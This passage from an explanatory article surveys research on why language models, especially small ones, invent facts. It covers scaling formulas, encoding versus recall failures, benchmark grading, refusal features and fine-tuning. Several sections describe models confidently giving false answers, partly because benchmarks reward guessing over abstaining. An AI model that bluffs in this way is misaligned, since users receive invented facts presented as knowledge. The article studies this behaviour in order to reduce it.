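How well a model recalls a fact should therefore depend on both the model's size and how often the fact appears in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects together by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "biometric voter registration". This produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with public databases, and a language model judged whether the reference suited the topic. Scores ran from 0 for an invented or irrelevant reference to 1 for a correct and relevant one.

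One of the five authors co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four compared the service with human reviewers. Its ratings matched the reviewers' 94% of the time, and it never rated an invented reference as real.

The researchers could not see the models' training data. As a stand-in for a topic's frequency, they used the number of works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. They then fitted a formula to 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

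score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works on climate change but only 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the sums inside the brackets are

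climate change: 1.48 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 = −1.50

rural dropout prevention: 1.48 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 1.51 − 5.19 = −3.61

The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.18 and 0.03. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 27 billion | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

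By this formula, a model needs about 27 times as many parameters to do as well on rural dropout prevention as on climate change. To score 0.90 on the rare topic, it would need about 33 trillion parameters with the published constants, or about 50 trillion according to Smith and colleagues. Both figures are far above the 1.6 trillion parameters of the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Some of that gap may come from the task itself, because a topic with 32 works offers far fewer correct references to choose from.

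The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds another 18 percentage points. Much of the rest must come from how developers train their models, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and the equally large Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Size is a good guide to how much a model knows, but a buyer comparing two models of equal size still needs to test both.

The smallest models had almost nothing to recall and filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

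The references that larger models got right were less famous than those that smaller models got right. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This is further evidence that extra parameters mostly add rarer facts, since the smaller model already has many of the common ones.

### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues base their formula on superposition. A model represents a fact as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. If the arrows for two facts are at right angles, reading one fact picks up nothing of the other. But a space with *N* dimensions has room for only *N* arrows at right angles to one another, and the training data contains far more facts than that. The arrows therefore have to overlap, so reading one fact also picks up a little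 of many others.

For arrows that point in random directions, the typical overlap is about 1/√*N*. This is the interference. The signal is the strength with which the model stored the fact, and it grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training. The model recalls the fact if

signal > 1/√*N*

Suppose a common fact has a signal of 0.5 and a rare one 0.05 (both numbers are invented). In a model with 100 dimensions, the interference is 0.1, so the model recalls only the common fact. With 10,000 dimensions, the interference drops to 0.01, and the model recalls both. Repeating the rare fact more often in training would also have helped the smaller model recall it, by raising its signal above 0.1.

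The formula is based on the ratio of signal to interference. Taking logarithms turns that ratio into a sum, which is why the formula adds a term for size to a term for frequency. Smith and colleagues say that this idea motivates the formula but doesn't prove it, and that other explanations could fit the same data. Their study covers only scholarly references in English, so the constants may well be different for definitions or historical dates, even if the general pattern is the same.

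### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If knowledge depends so regularly on size, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from what it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the second tier if Qwen 2.5 7B answers it correctly but Qwen 2.5 0.5B doesn't. Many of the questions ask when an institution was founded or what a computer scientist works on, because a model can't derive such answers from anything else it knows.

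Li tested 93 downloadable models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. The published estimates imply a line of roughly

accuracy in % = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

or 34% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 50% for one with 40 billion and 66% for one with 400 billion.

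To test the method, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as an estimate of 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B. Nine times out of ten, the true size is within a factor of 3.2 of the estimate, so a model estimated at 10 billion parameters probably has between 3 and 32 billion.

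The estimates for hosted models, whose sizes are secret, are much less reliable. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two faults. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but Li's code raised any negative score for a tier to zero, which inflated small models' scores. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC have little confidence in that number. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of hosted models. The revised version drops the penalty and 89 of the questions, and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5.

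Refusals also make a model look smaller than it is, because declining a question gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. Much of this gap probably comes from refusals, since Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%.

Newer models know hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month. Similarly, as noted earlier, Qwen3.5 4B reasons much better than its predecessor but recalls no more facts. Li argues that better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters but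 can't do the same for facts like founding years. The result also held up in Sturb and LawrenceC's checks, though the data are also consistent with a slow gain of up to 4 points a year.

Size here means the total number of parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters at each step, the total number was a better predictor of knowledge than the active number, and Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemma 4 26B A4B should therefore recall far more facts than an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, though perhaps slightly fewer than an ordinary one with 26 billion.

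Li's questions also show that a fact can be in the long tail even if its subject is famous. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly when the question asked for something's name or for the year it was founded. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject serves as a measure of its fame:

| Wikipedia editions | Name | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
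| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but only a few give the year it opened. A small model asked about a well-known subject may therefore describe it correctly in general but get a date wrong.

### Stored facts that a question does not reach

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. An error is an encoding failure if the fact isn't in the model's parameters, and a recall failure if it is there but the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

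Two tests check whether a model has encoded the fact. One gives the model the article's text up to the bassist's name and has it continue. The other gives it the same text followed by a question. The model gets eight attempts at each test, and it counts as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable answers in either test are right. The original wording is meant to give the model the best possible chance to produce what it stored.

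The test of recall leaves out the article. It consists of four questions, two that ask for the bassist and two that ask for the band, and a model has to pass all four. The researchers ran these questions with and without thinking on 13 models, including four sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
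| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 29% | 4% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 33% | 7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |

Gemma 3 4B theoretically has more than enough capacity to store all of Wikipedia's facts, but it failed to reproduce 57% of the facts in this sample even when given the preceding text. The figures for the 1B model are less certain than the rest because the graders couldn't score all its answers, but other ways of handling those answers still give an encoding failure rate of 78% or more.

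When a model small enough to run on a phone or an old laptop gets a fact wrong, the usual reason is that it never stored the fact, and rewording the question cannot fix that. Among the facts a model misses even with thinking, these encoding failures make up 87% for Gemma 3 1B, 66% for Gemma 3 4B, about half at 12 billion parameters, and only a quarter for GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that recall, not storage, is now the bottleneck therefore holds for the largest models but not for the small ones.

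A small model stores fewer facts and directly recalls a smaller share of those it stores. In the Gemma family, direct recall rises from 6% of stored facts at 1 billion parameters to 24%, 37% and then 47% at 27 billion. GPT-5 reaches 65%. The researchers write that greater size doesn't necessarily improve recall, since recall failures in the Gemma family rose from 13% to about 32% of all facts. But that measure favors the smallest models, which store so little that they have few facts they could fail to recall.

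Rare facts are harder for all the models, but for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Its direct recall of the encoded facts fell much further, from 85% to 63%. Gemma 3 4B had a far larger gap in encoding between the two groups. Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect encoding applies only to facts in Wikipedia. On the most obscure of Li's questions, the best models answered at most 28% correctly.

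The direction of the question matters as well. Nearly all the models did worse when they had to name the thing the article mentions first. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests the models had stored the connection but couldn't produce the answer without seeing it listed. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference.

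Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models couldn't recall directly, but only in hosted models trained to think. The Gemma 3 models had no such training, and the researchers prompted them to reason step by step instead. That recovered about 4% of such facts in the 1B model, 11% in the 4B model and 21% in the 27B model. It also made all but the smallest model less consistent, which is a problem for someone who asks a question only once. Those models answered more questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, but they answered fewer correctly nearly every time.

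Many newer local models have a trained thinking mode, which may work better than prompting, though Smith and colleagues found mixed results. Thinking raised Qwen3 8B's average score on scholarly references from 0.05 to 0.11, but it lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.23 to 0.17 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.29 to 0.21.

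## Why does the model guess instead of saying it does not know?

A language model guesses because its training rewards plausible answers and seldom rewards "I don't know". Developers first train it to imitate text, and then often train it to answer questions about facts it never stored. Most of the tests they use to compare models score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Large models guess for the same reasons, but a small one lacks the answer more often and has less capacity to tell true statements from false ones.

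### Producing true statements and judging them

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason for guessing at each stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

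The argument about pretraining starts from a task that is in some ways easier than answering, which is judging whether a given statement is true. Software can use any language model for this task by reading the probability the model assigns to a statement and accepting the statement as true if that probability is high enough. If many of these judgments are wrong, the model must also generate many false statements.

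To make this exact, let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. Half of the judge's test consists of true statements from the training text and half of false ones picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. If *J* is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong, then

error rate ≥ 2*J* − *V*/*E* − δ

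The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Here, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

Because the halves of the test have equal weight, 2*J* is the share of false statements the judge accepts plus the share of true ones it rejects. Every accepted false statement has a probability above 1/*E*, so the share accepted can't exceed the probability that the model produces one of them. The share of true statements rejected is within δ of the probability that the model produces something the judge would reject. A rejected statement is either false or one of at most *V* valid ones, each with a probability of 1/*E* or less, so the valid ones add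 at most *V*/*E*. Adding the two shares therefore bounds 2*J* by the error rate plus *V*/*E* plus δ.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the training text never mentions, and the model has to name a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are false, the judge's threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It misclassifies all the true statements and none of the false ones, which makes *J* one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

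A model that answered "I don't know" to all such questions would make no errors. The bound allows for this because the model would always give a reply that its training text hardly contains, so its δ would be close to 1. But pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because when δ is large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would make the model fit the text better, and training makes such improvements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-trained base model has to make errors. They don't think hallucination is inevitable in other systems, since a program with a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else.

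### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday that was not in its training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates the chance that the next question will be about a fact that never appeared in training.

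Take a training text with 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about people whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and 20 million are about people whose birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%. For *N* statements, the theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

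With *N* at 100 million and δ at zero, this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. A companion result shows that some calibrated method could keep the error rate to about 20.1%, so the lower bound is tight. But with only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

This bound doesn't include the number of parameters. It describes a learner that could remember every birthday it saw, even once. The experiments on storage showed that small models fall far short of this. Kalai and colleagues treat such shortcomings separately, as poor models, where *J* is the lowest share of mistakes any setting of the parameters could achieve. Their example is an old type of model that saw only the previous two words. After "completely out of", it could not tell whether "his mind" or "her mind" should follow, so it had to be wrong at least half the time. A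 small model without room for a fact is in a similar position, although the paper doesn't work out that case.

### Most tests give nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Under right-or-wrong grading, a randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score should have the model guess every time.

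They propose putting a confidence threshold *t* into each question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" zero, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so a guess pays exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table works this out for a guess with a 15% chance of being right, which is about how often Qwen3.5 4B's definite answers are right on AA-Omniscience, and for one with a 60% chance:

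| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | 15% guess | 60% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.40 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.50 | −3.00 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) The first row is ordinary grading, where even the worst guess earns some credit. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the rule in the second row.

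The company's own post about the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model. But if each wrong answer subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. The two models have about the same amount of knowledge, so nearly all of the difference in these scores comes from how often they guess.

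The grading argument is about developers' incentives, and it is less firmly established than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results. Announcing a penalty is also not enough, since the small Qwen models guessed on AA-Omniscience even though they were instructed to decline when unsure. Such an instruction can help only if training has taught the model to follow it.

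### Is it easier for a small model to know its limits?

OpenAI's post also argues that a small model may find it easier than a large one to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. The post adds that being well calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

The small Qwen models don't show this advantage, since they guessed about as readily as GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. But OpenAI says only that knowing its limits *can* be easier for a small model, and some small models do decline often. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested two small models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B declined 1.7%. Three billion parameters are therefore enough for a model to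 decline often, though a high refusal rate doesn't prove that it declines the questions it would get wrong.

The Māori example also makes the problem look easier than it usually is, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can recognize the whole subject as unfamiliar. On most topics, a small model has partial knowledge, like the model with some knowledge of Māori. For example, it may describe a scythe well without having stored what a snath is.

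### Limited memory makes some false statements look true

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that treating everything the model has not seen as false also takes memory. This approach might avoid the unseen-birthday problem, since the model would decline whenever a possible answer was not among the facts it had learned. But the model would have to tell its stored facts apart from a vast number of plausible falsehoods, a task computer scientists call membership testing.

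The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and are scattered at random among a much larger number of plausible statements. Every other statement counts as false. The data contain no errors and training works perfectly, but the model can use only a fixed number of bits per fact. It gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 and is scored by log-loss, a penalty that grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong.

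Guo and Li show that the best possible model under these conditions gives all the facts the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero. The remaining false statements get exactly the same confidence as the facts, and their share depends only on the number of bits *b* stored per fact:

share of false statements accepted = 2^(−*b*)

Imagine a million rare words and a million possible meanings. That makes a trillion pairings, of which a million are true. With 8 bits per true pairing, one megabyte in all, the model accepts 1 in 256 of the false ones:

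| Bits per fact | False pairings accepted | False meanings accepted per word |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 62,500 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3,906 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 244 |

If the model is trained on equal numbers of true and false pairings, the confidence that minimizes its penalty is 1/(1 + 2^(−*b*)), which is 99.6% at 8 bits. It would give that same confidence to the true meaning of "snath" and to thousands of false ones. Any confidence cutoff that removed the false meanings would also remove the true one.

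Whether this is the best use of memory depends on the penalty. Guo and Li's second result, for models that accept or reject each statement, implies that a model with the same 8 bits per fact could reject half of the true pairings and accept only 1 in 262,144 of the false ones, or about four per word. Giving up half the facts would remove 99.9% of the accepted falsehoods. A reader who fears being misled might prefer that, but training with log-loss doesn't lead to it. As the number of plausible statements grows, removing every falsehood would take unlimited memory or a model that rejects everything.

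The researchers tested the prediction on very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, that learned to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings got the same high confidence as true ones. For the size they plotted in detail, the models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model small enough for a phone, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Those runs used 14% to 22% more than the minimum.

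In all these tests the model judged a string supplied to it, whereas answering a question means producing one. The theorem also leaves out the patterns that real facts have. Still, it explains why limited memory would lead to confident errors as well as forgotten facts. It also shows where OpenAI's suggestion stops working. A model needs little memory to recognize an unfamiliar language, because the language has an obvious pattern. To recognize which of a million unrelated facts it has stored, it needs memory for each one, and using one bit less per fact doubles the share of falsehoods it accepts.

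### How models recognize familiar names

Some models have an internal signal for whether they know about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small enough for a laptop. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of input. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

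In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to names the model knew, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the chat version answered 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and much less often when they removed it. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

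The features came from the base model, so the model could already recognize names before post-training. Post-training seems to have connected this ability to refusing. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hosted model, and found a related mechanism. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" reply are active by default in any conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person, but for Michael Jordan it answers "basketball". When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

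This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he had not written. The familiar-name features were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. This failure is probably common in small models, because they recognize many subjects whose dates and details they have not stored.

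Tests suggest that small models do not always decline to answer by default. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* found no default refusal in the base model, which is unsurprising before post-training. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin made "basketball" the top prediction for Batkin, raising its probability from 3.4% to 12.5%. This is weak evidence about recognition because those features may simply have carried information about Jordan.

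Kazei's results for the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B are more telling. Kazei asked 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, sorted by whether the answer dates from before or after the point where the model's training text ends:

| Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

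The model gave 156 wrong answers about older facts and did not decline once. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. It declined only questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year, and its refusals almost always began with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. The most likely explanation is that it learned to decline questions with recent dates but did not learn to decline questions about obscure facts. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, but a stricter grader with web search mostly agreed with its grades.

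Kazei also pushed the model's internal state toward or away from refusing. A push toward refusal made 97% of previously wrong answers open with refusal phrases, but only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. A strong push away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and very few into right ones, so the refusals were not hiding facts that the model knew.

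Kazei found no feature that marks a made-up answer. Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default whether or not it has the fact, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly.

Kazei attributes this contrast to post-training, because Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues quote a statement in the Gemma 2 report that examples of refusals improved factuality. Comparing two models from different companies can't show whether size or training matters more. But hallucination rates within the Qwen3.5 family hardly change between 4 and 9 billion parameters, which also points to training.

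### Fine-tuning on facts a model has not stored

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples that pair questions with good answers. Suppose one example pairs "What is a snath?" with "the handle of a scythe". A base model that has stored this fact learns to state it when asked. A model that has not stored it can still learn the form of the answer, which is a short, confident definition. Thousands of such examples can teach the model to give confident definitions whether or not it has the facts.

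Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by adding new facts to fine-tuning data. According to *PRISM* (2026), they found that a model hallucinates more as it learns the unfamiliar examples. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination can fall at first and rise only later. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews other experiments, which found that a larger share of new facts leads to more hallucination. They also found that a fine-tuned model answers unknown questions by imitating the answers it saw for unknown training examples. The model will therefore tend to answer confidently if those examples contain confident facts, and should tend to refuse if they contain refusals.

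Teaching a model new facts can also cause errors about facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model taught that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect. "Bergadena" resembles a real city's name, so the new fact overlaps with what the model has stored about real cities, and the errors increase with the overlap. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before fine-tuning, reduced these errors.

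In the most relevant experiment for small models, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 4B on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. They split each answer into claims and had a larger model write five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. By this standard, the base model knew 79.4% of the claims, so about a fifth of the claims that ordinary fine-tuning would train it to state were new to it.

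They then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, fine-tuned the model on the result and asked it for biographies of 500 people. They compared it with models fine-tuned in other ways:

| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3 4B | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
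| Original answers minus low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Original answers minus claims it couldn't recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| Alibaba's own post-training | 243 | 6,100 | about 4,000 |

The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages. Removing the claims that the base model couldn't recall cut unsupported claims by more than three quarters, but it also halved the number of supported claims. Part of the rise in refusals may simply come from direct examples, because the rewriting program could replace an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left. This problem doesn't affect the third row, where removing claims that the base model gave a low probability cut unsupported claims by almost a third, with no more refusals and hardly any loss of supported claims.

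The last row shows how much the type of question can affect how often a 4B model declines to answer. Alibaba's July 2025 release of Qwen3 4B declined almost half of the biographies. On AA-Omniscience, a model from the same release rarely declined and had a hallucination rate of 84%, though the two tests may have used different variants.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

Developers often fine-tune a small model on answers from a larger one, a method called distillation. The research on unknown facts gives reason to expect that this increases guessing, because the larger model will state many facts that the smaller one has not stored. The larger model also declines questions based on the limits of its own stored facts. If it has stored the meaning of "snath", it will give a confident definition for the smaller model to copy, even if the smaller model should learn to answer "I don't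 know".

Training on correct answers from the larger model would not solve this. Kalai and colleagues already assume in their bound that every training example is true, and they mention distillation as a case where the examples are dialogues. Using the small model's own answers to avoid unfamiliar facts is not enough either. When Becker and colleagues tried this, the model made slightly more unsupported claims (second row of their results), probably because its own answers already contained errors.

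The form of the training signal may also matter. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the token in the example as the only right one. In some kinds of distillation, the smaller model learns from targets that spread probability over several tokens. If the larger model gives "handle" 60% and "blade" 20%, the smaller one learns to be less certain too. *PRISM* cites a 2025 study in which such targets reduced overconfidence. However, these targets reflect the larger model's uncertainty, which will be too low for a fact that only the larger model has stored.

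The claim that distillation makes small models guess more is therefore a prediction, which Becker and colleagues' method could test. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a small base model on a larger model's full answers, and a second copy on the same answers without the claims that the base model can't recall. They would have to drop any answer that had too little left, to avoid teaching refusals directly.

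## What goes wrong when the question asks for a definition?

A small model can write a convincing definition of almost any term, including one that does not exist. When researchers asked models with fewer than 10 billion parameters about invented terms, the models described from under 10% to over 90% of them as real, depending on the model and the kind of term. Models also make mistakes when defining real terms, such as confusing a word with a similar one or adding a false date to an otherwise correct answer.

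### Why definitions invite invention

The question "What does X mean?" presupposes that X means something, while "Does the term X exist?" does not. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested language models with both kinds of question on invented terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by recombining parts of real ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, accepted 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 55% when asked what they meant. Part of this gap may come from a general tendency to answer "no" to existence questions.

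Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because "When did X first emerge?" also assumes that X exists, and most of the small models invented fewer dates than meanings. Gemma 2 9B explained 28% of the terms but gave a date for only 5%. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning has a wider range of plausible answers than a question about a date. Questions about a term's etymology, uses or related concepts are just as open-ended, and also drew more inventions than questions about dates and places.

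A model can easily learn the form of a definition without learning what any particular word means. Most definitions name a broader category and then a distinguishing feature, as in "a type of knot used by sailors". *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) describes a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on dictionary entries with example sentences. Its score for matching the wording of reference definitions fell from 21.98 to 0.87 when the example sentences were missing. The researchers think such training may teach a model the style of a dictionary without improving its recall of meanings. Part of the fall may be due to the change in format from the training entries.

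The parts of a name also suggest a meaning. This often helps with real terms, as Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) found in *KoAGE* when they asked models to define recent Korean words. Thirteen hosted models correctly defined 37% of the institutional terms, most of which are strings of nouns that together give the meaning, but only 27% of the colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations that leave out much of the original words. But an invented term can have meaningful parts too. "Hemophilia lymphoma", invented by Jung and Gonen, combines a bleeding disorder with a cancer, and a model needs only a plausible link between the two to describe this nonexistent disease.

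### Five kinds of wrong definition

The most obvious error is inventing a meaning for a term that doesn't exist. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up species names by mixing real ones, then asked models about them. A Claude model described one, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as a flowering plant native to Mexico. The second half of the name may have suggested this, since a real cactus, *Mammillaria brandegeei*, grows in Baja California.

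A model can also confuse a real term with a similar one. In *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined the Japanese word for "big" and included the sense "not worrying about small things", which belongs to an idiom with the word for "broad" (literally "having a broad heart"). *Spanish Built Factual Freectianary (Spanish-BFF)* (2023), on an early AI-generated dictionary of Spanish, reports a related problem with GPT-3, whose definitions of some new words pointed to a related term instead.

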